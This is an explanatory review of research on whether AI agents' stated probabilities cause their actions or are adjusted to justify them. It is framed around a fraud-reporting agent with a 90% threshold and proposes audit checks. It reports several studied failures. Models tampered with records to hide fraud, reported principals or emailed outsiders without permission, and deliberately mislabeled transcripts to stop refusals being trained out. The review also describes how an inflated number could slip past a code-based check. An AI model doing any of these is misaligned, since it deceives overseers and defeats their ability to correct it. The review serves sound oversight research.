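The wording of the request mattered most for conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved their choices closer to those with the highest average payoff (in this example, the gamble, which averages 4,000). Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much the same way however the request was worded.

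The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. If a model wrote "A" and then explained why, the request for an explanation must have influenced the choice, because the explanation didn't exist yet. If the model explained first, it may have worked out a better choice while explaining.

Either effect would be a problem for a company that uses an AI agent to report suppliers for fraud. An agent that passes a test where it only decides which suppliers to report may report different ones when it also has to justify each report.

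### When a model needs a high number to act

None of these studies required a model to state a particular number before it could act, so greater confidence in a latitude didn't give Gemma any new options. The fraud agent's 90% rule forbids a report at 85%, so a higher number could allow it to report. These experiments can't show whether such a rule makes post-hoc inflation worse.

An experimenter could find out by comparing the agent's inflation with and without the rule. Suppose the agent states an 80% probability of fraud in a fresh conversation and 85% after it has decided to report the supplier. The inflation is 5 points. With the 90% rule in both prompts, it again states 80% in the fresh conversation but 92% after deciding to report, so the inflation is 12 points. The need to satisfy the rule then accounts for

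(92 − 80) − (85 − 80) = 7 points.

Including the rule in the fresh conversation controls for any effect of merely mentioning 90%. Changing the threshold, as in the earlier test for fitting, would be another check, because ordinary choice-supportive bias should raise the stated probability by about the same amount whatever the threshold.

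## Stated beliefs while an agent reasons and acts step by step

An agent may write hundreds of words of reasoning before each action, and both its beliefs and its preferred action can change as it writes. The experiments so far mostly compared one probability with one choice, so they could not show which changed first. Two studies of agents playing games look at this process more closely, one by interrupting a model's reasoning and the other by asking for a probability on every turn.

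### Estimating beliefs and values in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and chose left, right, up or down.

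Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. First, they asked it separate questions, such as whether the square to the left was a wall, and measured its reported beliefs by the token probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unknown", not by numbers the model wrote. Second, they trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from the model's internal activity.

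They inferred the model's values from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Each situation has a value g, and a move is more likely if it leads to a situation with a higher value:

probability of a move = exp(g after that move) / sum of exp(g) over all four moves.

If one move leads to a situation worth 1 and the other three lead to situations worth 0, the first has a probability of 2.72/5.72, or about 48%. The researchers adjusted the values until the formula fitted the model's moves as well as possible.

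They measure the belief-action gap as the expected value an agent loses by not choosing the best move under the estimated belief. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in one square and a 20% chance that it is in the next. Moving up is worth 3 from the first square and 0 from the second, or 2.4 on average. Moving right is worth 1 from the first and 2 from the second, or 1.2 on average. If the agent moves right, the gap is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2.

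The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though the probes became less certain about the agent's position. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The evidence for this is weak, however. The formula correctly predicted only 45% of new moves made after reasoning and 29% of those made without it, while guessing among the four moves would get 25%. A vaguer estimate of position also tends to shrink the gap by itself, because it brings the average values of the four moves closer together. An alternative measure is how much worse the agent's move is than the best move from each possible position. In situations that the probes hadn't been trained on, this loss fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

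### The commitment point

In the most informative part of the study, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, forced it to answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They define the commitment point as the earliest interruption after which the preferred move never changed. This analysis doesn't depend on the inferred values.

The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point, which typically came about halfway through. This counts against the model having already chosen and written its reasoning only to justify the choice. The stated probabilities could have driven the choice, or a shared cause could have produced both, since the choice could develop during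 the reasoning in either case.

The model could also adjust a stated probability to match a preference it had already formed, because about half of the reasoning came after the preference had settled. A reader couldn't easily tell from the text when that happened. In the 753 decisions with a clear written conclusion, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens before the conclusion appeared. Part of this gap comes from the definition, though, because a sentence counted as the conclusion only if the model never mentioned a different move afterwards.

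The commitment point is also known only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its preferred move a probability above 90%, it had a 9% chance of switching later, so an observer couldn't have been sure the choice was final.

### Beliefs before and after commitment

In the 45 decisions with reports from both before and after the commitment point, average reported uncertainty fell from 0.392 bits to 0.336. For a yes-or-no question, that is like going from 92% sure to 94%. The accuracy of the reports barely changed, from 82.8% to 83.0%.

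Post-hoc inflation would raise certainty without raising accuracy, but so could a shared cause that made both the belief and the choice firmer. Uncertainty might also have fallen just because the model had reasoned for longer. The averages cover everything before the commitment point and everything after it, so they can't show a sudden change at that point. Comparing settled and unsettled decisions at the same stage of reasoning would help separate these explanations.

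The model's individual beliefs rarely changed when its preferred move did. Okcu and colleagues tracked six reports about adjacent walls, the key and the door. At least one report changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of the 682 cases (2.1%) where the preferred move changed. When the preference switched from a best move to a worse one, all six reports often stayed correct. In three selected failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to move in that direction.

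These results are evidence that the beliefs the researchers measured did not drive the model's decisions. But all six questions were about facts plainly visible on the grid, and none asked about routes. A model is more likely to switch from moving up to moving right because it concludes that going up leads to a dead end than because it changes its mind about a visible fact. The count also ignores changes in probability that did not affect whether an answer was correct.

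Okcu and colleagues trained a program to predict when the model was about to abandon a best move, and the program predicted better when it was also given the model's reported beliefs. This is consistent with the reports and the choice sharing a cause, but it doesn't rule out that the beliefs had some influence on the choice.

### Transplanted reasoning

To test whether the written reasoning affects the action, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the transplanted reasoning had led to, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. It gave 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

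The action therefore changed with the transplanted text. This supports the view that reasoning drives decisions in a broad sense, because a choice fixed before the reasoning would not have changed with the text. It doesn't show that a stated belief caused the change, since the text also contained plans, coordinates and sometimes a recommended move. The pairs may also be atypical. Even with the shortest transplants, about a tenth of the original reasoning, the associated move had a probability of roughly 0.6 or more, whereas in the main experiment the eventual move averaged only 0.35 at that stage.

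A single added sentence could also change the model's move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim that the second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to that move if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and still switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

This resembles the proposed test of replacing the fraud agent's written 95% with 60%, but here the inserted sentence names the action itself. Inserting a false claim, such as that a wall blocks the agent's path, would better test whether written beliefs drive actions.

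Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from its activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But a steering vector built for a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the activity at all 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. These failures don't rule out a shared cause, because the choice may depend on information elsewhere in the text that the model can still read.

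*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports similar evidence from strategic games, where models' internal beliefs influenced their actions less than beliefs written into the prompt did. Neither consistently led to higher payoffs. An agent may therefore act on a written probability even when its internal estimate has little influence.

### Confident captures in hidden-information chess

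In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested a model's beliefs about a hidden fact in a variant of chess. Each player has one piece called the Regent and loses if the opponent captures it. The king starts as the Regent, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer this status to another piece. The software records every transfer, so Joshi could check the model's beliefs after the game.

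On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy pieces might be the Regent. Joshi describes the belief as separate from the move, but the model gave both in one response, so either could have influenced the other. The main model, Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played against a fixed chess program.

Of the 62 pieces the model captured after giving them at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, one was the Regent (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). A calibrated model would have been right at least half the time.

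The beliefs were clearly inaccurate at the moment of action, but this doesn't show that choosing to capture a piece raised the model's probability for it. Suppose each piece a model captures has a 10% chance of being the Regent. The model usually states 10%, but in one capture in ten it mistakenly states 70%. Out of 600 captures, about 60 would have a stated probability above 50%, and only about six of those would be right. The model would look badly overconfident in those 60 cases even if capturing had no effect on its beliefs.

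Looking only at captures makes this selection more severe, because players can capture only exposed pieces, and Joshi notes that an exposed piece is less likely to be the Regent. This could explain the high probabilities without inflation. They are still errors, because the model had information about which pieces were exposed and its estimates should have reflected it.

Another sign of a general problem with the beliefs is that, over all turns after the first few, they were worse than giving every remaining enemy piece the same probability. Joshi argues that general overconfidence can't explain the result because about 99% of the excess error at captures came from the high-confidence ones. But the error measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. Giving 90% to something false produces an error of 0.81, while giving it 10% produces an error of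 0.01, so a few very confident mistakes would account for most of the total error in any overconfident model.

Most captures also seem to have had little to do with beliefs about the Regent. In a test of 91 captures, the model had named the captured piece as a possible Regent in 26% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. If beliefs drove captures, or if the model fitted its beliefs to them, it should have named the captured pieces more often. In one game, it gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being the Regent, captured a different piece for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the Regent. The test is only rough evidence, because Joshi's descriptions of which captures it included conflict.

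The other models did better, but the samples were small. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The task may also have been nearly impossible after the first few turns. No method that Joshi tried reliably beat equal probabilities against this opponent, so the model was wrong to be confident.

Researchers could test whether captures inflate the model's stated probabilities by asking for only the probabilities in a separate context with the same board. Repeating this on turns when the model captured nothing would show how much the probabilities change even without a capture.

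### Choices that precede the written reasoning

If a model has chosen before it starts to reason, any probability it states while reasoning cannot have produced that choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early choices in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one.

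A linear probe of a model's activity just before its first word of reasoning predicted whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of questions. Esakkiraja and colleagues then built a steering vector from the difference in activity between cases where the model called a tool and those where it didn't. At the highest strength, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

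The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't. After steering, it argued that setting the volume to 100 was the right response. This shows that a model can justify an action that something else caused, although the researchers didn't test whether it would also adjust a stated probability.

Two weaknesses leave it uncertain whether the models had chosen in advance. The steering continued throughout the reasoning and the final answer, so it could have changed the decision at any stage. Esakkiraja and colleagues also don't report how well the prompt alone predicts the decision. Some prompts offered no tools, so a probe might succeed by detecting whether a suitable tool was available.

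Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, included this control and got a different result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent, which is closer to deciding whether to report a supplier. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its activity predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation text alone. After the model reasoned, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

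A probe can detect such choices at the point where the early probe failed. One reached 0.997 there when Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. The reasoning model therefore seems to have made most of its decisions while it reasoned, although the probe at the end may have partly detected a conclusion already in the text.

The difference may depend on how much the model needs to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models that weren't specially trained to reason. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes usually predicted their answers to questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport with an AUROC above 0.9. On logic puzzles, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering the models along the probe's direction changed their answers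 more often than steering with random vectors of the same size, but it had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a probe partway through the reasoning can predict the option a model is about to mention much better than the one it will finally choose, so such probes need particular care.

None of these studies collected stated probabilities, so they can't show whether models adjust their probabilities to match choices they have already made. The fraud agent might decide about an obviously forged invoice before it reasons, but about an ambiguous one only after reasoning. An experimenter could use a probe to identify suppliers the agent was inclined to report before it reasoned, then check whether it inflated its written probabilities mainly for those suppliers. This would suggest that the agent was adjusting its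 probabilities to justify its choices.

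## A reporting threshold checked only through the model's own number

Suppose the company's invoices now suggest that its finance director is paying a supplier he secretly owns. He is also the agent's principal, meaning that he gives the agent its instructions and it acts on his behalf. The company allows the agent to report a principal to the audit committee only if it is at least 90% sure of fraud. If the agent raises its written probability to justify a report, its log will look the same as that of an agent that followed the rule.

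The agent reads the files, decides to report him, and then writes that the probability of fraud is 95%. In a separate context, with the same files but no mention of the rule or of a report, it puts the probability at 80%. An auditor who reads the log sees a 95% probability, a 90% threshold and a report, so the agent appears to have complied. But the rule didn't constrain the agent, because it had decided to report before it stated a probability, and its separate estimate was below the threshold.

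### Three explanations for the same log

The log would contain the same entry under each of the three hypotheses about how numbers and actions are related.

| Hypothesis | How the agent reached the entry | Log | What the separate 80% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number drives the action | It estimated 95%, compared this with 90%, and reported | 95%, report | Its reasoning happened to differ between the conversations |
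| The agent fits the number to the action | It decided to report, then wrote a number that allowed it | 95%, report | This was its estimate when it had nothing to justify |
| A shared cause | An overall impression of the files led to both the number and the report | 95%, report | The files made a weaker impression in the other conversation |

A longer log doesn't help an auditor tell whether the agent's numbers drive its reports or the agent fits the numbers to the reports afterwards. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance of fitting. Either kind of agent would write a number of at least 90% beside every report, so the log is equally likely under both hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the auditor should still put the chance of fitting at 30% after 1,000 compliant entries.

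Software can guarantee that the log contains exactly what the agent wrote and did, in the right order, but the log still wouldn't show why the agent wrote 95%. Even if the number comes before the report, the agent may have decided before writing it. In the grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move had usually settled hundreds of tokens before the model wrote a clear conclusion.

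The auditor would learn much only from an entry that breaks the rule. A report at 85% would show that the agent had broken the rule and hadn't adjusted its number to hide this. An agent that always adjusts its numbers to match its decisions would never produce such an entry.

### An agent that states 95% and stays silent

In the opposite failure, the agent writes 95% and sends no report. This entry is strong evidence against fitting, since an agent choosing its number to justify not reporting would have written one below 90%. It also shows that a number above the threshold was not enough to make the agent report. However, the auditor will see such entries only if the agent has to record a probability for every case it reviews, reported or not.

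A model that states 95% and stays silent may not be breaking the rule, because "report only if at least 90% sure" permits a report without requiring one. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a blog post, proposes that a model deciding whether to report should weigh the severity of the misconduct as well as its probability, and ask whether it lacks context that only a human employee might have. A model following that policy could reasonably stay silent about a trivial fraud it was almost certain of.

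The agent may also be following its developer's rules. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" on their own initiative. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic ones. A company that wants a report whenever the probability reaches 90% has to say so explicitly and then test whether the agent complies.

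Agents do fail to report serious misconduct. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that most of the 16 models tested suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Lynch and colleagues placed models on the laptop of a fictional startup founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide this from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The researchers caution against ranking models by these rates because they developed the scenario by trying it on particular models.

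These results don't show whether the agents judged fraud to be likely. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs without ever writing that it was concealing fraud. In another run it recognised the problem and refused, and in another it warned the investors without permission. A probability recorded in each run could help distinguish an agent that missed the fraud from one that recognised it and helped anyway. But an agent that was going to help the founder anyway could also understate the probability.

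### What experiments on reporting have recorded

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the reporting experiments, in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*. They asked ten models to summarise documents in 303 invented workplaces, each of which contained something a model might report, from a concealed product hazard to an employee looking for another job. Each workplace had five documents with relevant evidence, five routine ones and a list of contacts, and the models could send email.

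The basic prompt told the agent to act according to its values and didn't ask for reports. Six of the ten models still sent some. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported in more than 90% of scenarios and GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, while the other four of those six reported much less often. The researchers then used another model to rewrite the prompt to encourage reporting. With the new prompt, nine of the ten models reported in 75% to 97% of scenarios.

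The evidence in the documents was the same under both prompts, so the increase came from the instructions. Even under the new prompt, most of the models sent no reports in 27 further scenarios with nothing to report, which suggests they weren't ignoring the evidence. But the researchers had used those scenarios to develop the prompt, so the result may overstate how well the models avoid false reports elsewhere.

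In 36% of runs in scenarios about employees' private lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported its principal, the employer, to government bodies for surveilling staff. It sometimes reported the employee as well. An auditor who saw a single "probability of misconduct" in the log could not tell whether it referred to the employer or the employee.

The company's rule is similarly ambiguous when an act is certain but harmless. Anthropic used the tool described in *Petri* (2025) to test 14 models in simulated scenarios run by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri*, models sometimes tried to report conduct explicitly described as harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. An agent could correctly be 99% sure that the discharge happened and still have no wrongdoing to report, so the rule has to specify what the agent must be 90% sure of.

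Most of these studies measure only what the agent does. Jeong and colleagues counted emails and extra files, and scored the quality of the summaries. In SnitchBench, an earlier test of the same behaviour, another model checks the logs for attempts to contact government agencies or the media, according to the instructions Willison quotes.

*Why did my model do that?* comes closer to recording a belief, because it compares the motives an agent gave with what affected its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 often disclosed misconduct when it had to write an email about a company's funding, and it gave many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario reduced disclosure more than any other change, although ethics wasn't the motive the model cited most often. A stated motive is not a probability, but here too the agent's account of its decision was a poor guide to what caused it.

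None of these experiments appears to have recorded both a model's stated probability of wrongdoing and its decision to report it. Any conclusion about a 90% reporting rule is therefore an inference from other tasks, such as betting, diagnosis and answering questions. Reporting a principal may differ from these tasks because models' training deals with it directly, and a model may be strongly inclined for or against it.

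### How an auditor could look behind the number

An auditor rarely learns whether the finance director committed fraud. An investigation may end without a clear answer, and if the agent stays silent there may be no investigation. Checks that don't require knowing the true outcome are therefore much easier to use.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Needs the true outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
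| Ask for the number before the action | Little by itself | A decision that the agent made before writing the number | No |
| Ask in a separate context | Inflation caused by the rule or the report | Errors that affect both contexts | No |
| Change the threshold | Numbers that move with the rule | The difference between driving and a shared cause | No |
| Look for numbers just above 90% | Frequent small adjustments | Larger adjustments, such as from 80% to 95% | No |
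| Apply the rule in code | Attempted reports below 90%, which it blocks | Inflated numbers | Not to apply it, but to check that 90% is accurate |
| Test whether actions add information | Reports that track guilt better than the number does | Inflation unrelated to guilt | Yes |

### Asking before the action or in a separate context

An agent that must state its number before acting can't send the report and then choose a number to match. But the number can still reflect an inclination to act, as the confidence ratings Kumaran studied may have.

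A number from a separate context is more useful because the agent has no report to justify there. But auditors can easily misread the difference between 80% and 95%. Suppose the agent is honest and its number drives its action, but its estimates vary between conversations, following a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Its estimate will then exceed 90% in about one conversation in six, and will average about 95% in those conversations.

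An auditor who checks only the cases this agent reported, and asks for the probability again in a separate context, will find 95% in the log and 80% in the new conversation. This will happen even though the agent never inflated its estimates, because the reporting rule selected the conversations in which its estimate happened to be high.

To avoid this error, the auditor should repeat both conversations many times and include the runs in which the agent doesn't report. The honest agent will average 80% in both contexts and report in about a sixth of the runs that contain the rule. An agent that fits its numbers will report in most of those runs and average about 95% in them. With 25 runs of each conversation, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be

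10 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 2.8 points,

so a real gap of 15 points would be easy to detect.

The comparison still misses any mistake the agent makes in both contexts, such as overestimating the chance of fraud whenever a payment goes to an offshore account. The comparison works best when the agent receives a fixed set of files. An agent that searches for its own evidence may open different files each time, and copying its notes into the separate conversation could also copy its verdict.

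### Changing the threshold

As in the earlier test for fitting, the auditor can raise or lower the threshold and see whether the number or the action changes. Neither result depends on whether the director is guilty. The main difficulty is that a stricter threshold may also make the agent more cautious in general. The prompts Jeong and colleagues tested show that reporting can depend strongly on wording.

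Testing several cases at several thresholds can help separate these effects. Suppose the agent gives three suspects probabilities of 85%, 92% and 99%. It should report all three at a threshold of 80%, the last two at 90%, and only the last at 97%. If the stricter wording merely discourages reporting, the agent may become less likely to report each suspect, including the one at 99%. If the agent fits its numbers to its decisions, it may keep reporting all three and raise their probabilities to meet the threshold.

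The auditor has to run this test on copies of the files, since the real agent may already have sent its report. The agent may recognise the copies as a test and behave differently. In 12 of 20 runs of another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Even a clear result would not show whether the number drives the action or the two share a cause. But an agent that applies the threshold consistently to some internal estimate may be good enough for a company if the estimate is accurate.

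### Numbers just above the threshold

If an agent often raises its estimates just enough to report, its log should contain unusually many numbers slightly above 90% and unusually few slightly below. For example, 40 cases between 90% and 94% and only five between 85% and 89% would look suspicious. An auditor can check this without knowing the true outcomes or running new conversations, but needs many cases.

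Rounding makes the pattern hard to interpret. Dai and Wang found that three values made up most of each model's confidence ratings, so many numbers at 90% or 95% may mean only that the model tends to give round numbers. In one of Kumaran's tests, a model wrote 100 for almost every answer, which would leave no pattern to examine around the threshold. The auditor could compare the log with numbers from separate contexts, or set the threshold at 87% and see whether the cluster moves.

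An honest agent can also produce a cluster. Suppose it opens one file after another, updates its estimate each time, and reports as soon as it reaches 90%. Most of its reports will have numbers just above 90%, even though it inflated none of them. If it updates correctly, at least 90% of those reports will be right, but we can't confirm this without the true outcomes. But an agent that always writes 95% or 100% when it wants to report leaves no cluster just above 90%, so the agent in the original example could pass this check.

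### Applying the rule in code

The company can have code, rather than the agent, check the stated probability and send a report only if it is at least 90%. The number then determines whether the report is sent, so writing 80% would block it. Wang and colleagues found that a similar rule improved all ten tested models' scores on difficult questions. But they applied the rule after the models had stated their confidence, and the models didn't know that code would use it.

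An agent that knows about the rule and is inclined to report has a reason to write a higher number. The best evidence that models respond to such reasons comes from a labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a political surveillance system. The models had to label each transcript compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the correct label was always non-compliant.

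When the prompt said developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said they would instead train against the behaviour in compliant transcripts, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct labels were the same in both cases, so the stated use of the labels must have caused the change. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the literal answer was non-compliant before giving the other label.

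This mislabeling closely resembles an agent writing 95% because 80% would block a report, though it involves a label rather than a probability. The effect may also depend on the strength of a model's preference about the outcome. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and four models from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of cases.

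A stricter definition of non-compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label. A stricter definition may be less effective for probabilities, because files that support a probability of 80% don't clearly contradict one of 95% the way a transcript can contradict a label.

A better safeguard is to take the number from a separate context in which the model doesn't know how the number will be used. The company should also average several answers. If estimates average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single answer exceeds 90% about one time in six, so an agent that reviews the same files four times has about a 50% chance of exceeding 90% at least once. An average of 25 answers would almost never exceed it.

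The safeguard can still fail if the agent chooses which files the separate conversation contains. The code must also control every way of sending a report. Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed some addresses that weren't on the contact list Jeong and colleagues provided. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors about a misleading safety claim. When the system blocked the email, Claude helped an employee write a post that raised the issue with other companies.

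The code can run without the true outcomes, but the company needs them to check that a stated 90% is right nine times in ten. This check takes many cases. If only 70% of the reports at this level were correct, a random sample of ten would still contain nine or more correct reports about 15% of the time. The company would learn even less about cases below 90%, because the code blocks those reports and they may go uninvestigated.

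### Whether reports carry information that the number lacks

Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test checks whether an agent's actions help predict the truth once its stated probability is known. The test would be useless on the logged numbers if the agent always complies with the reporting threshold. Every case at 95% then has a report and every case at 85% has none, so the action gives no information beyond the number, and an agent that chose every number to fit its decision would pass.

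The test is more informative when the probabilities come from a separate context. Suppose the agent gives each of 50 suspects an 80% probability of guilt in separate conversations, then reports 20 of them and writes 95% beside each report. If 19 of the 20 are guilty, compared with 21 of the other 30, the agent's choice of whom to report reflects information missing from the 80% estimates. It fails the sufficiency test, although its 95% was accurate. If instead 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 30 are guilty, the rate is 80% in both groups, so the agent passes the test even though its 95% was inflated.

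A pass therefore doesn't prove that the logged number is honest. Auditors also need to compare the number with how often the suspects the agent reported were guilty. The companion monotonicity test doesn't require the true outcome, but an agent can pass it without following the 90% rule.

Even when nobody knows who is guilty, an auditor can check whether other facts change how often a model reports at the same stated probability. A comment on *Why did my model do that?* gives disclosure rates from the funding-email experiment of 88% when the recipient was the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. The recipient's identity is not evidence of misconduct, so the probability should have been the same each time. A model can reasonably prefer to tell the board rather than the landlord, but if it had to apply the same 90% threshold to every recipient, a difference this large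 would show that something besides the probability affected its reports.

Invented cases could supply the missing outcomes, because their designers decide who is guilty. The scenarios by Jeong and colleagues could be a starting point, but most of their evidence is meant to be clear, and a 90% rule matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A better set would contain many cases with the same ambiguous evidence, and the director would be guilty in 80% of them. Researchers could ask for a probability in a separate context, then run the agent with the rule and record both its number and its action. This would show whether the agent inflated its numbers and whether its reports were more accurate than those numbers suggested.
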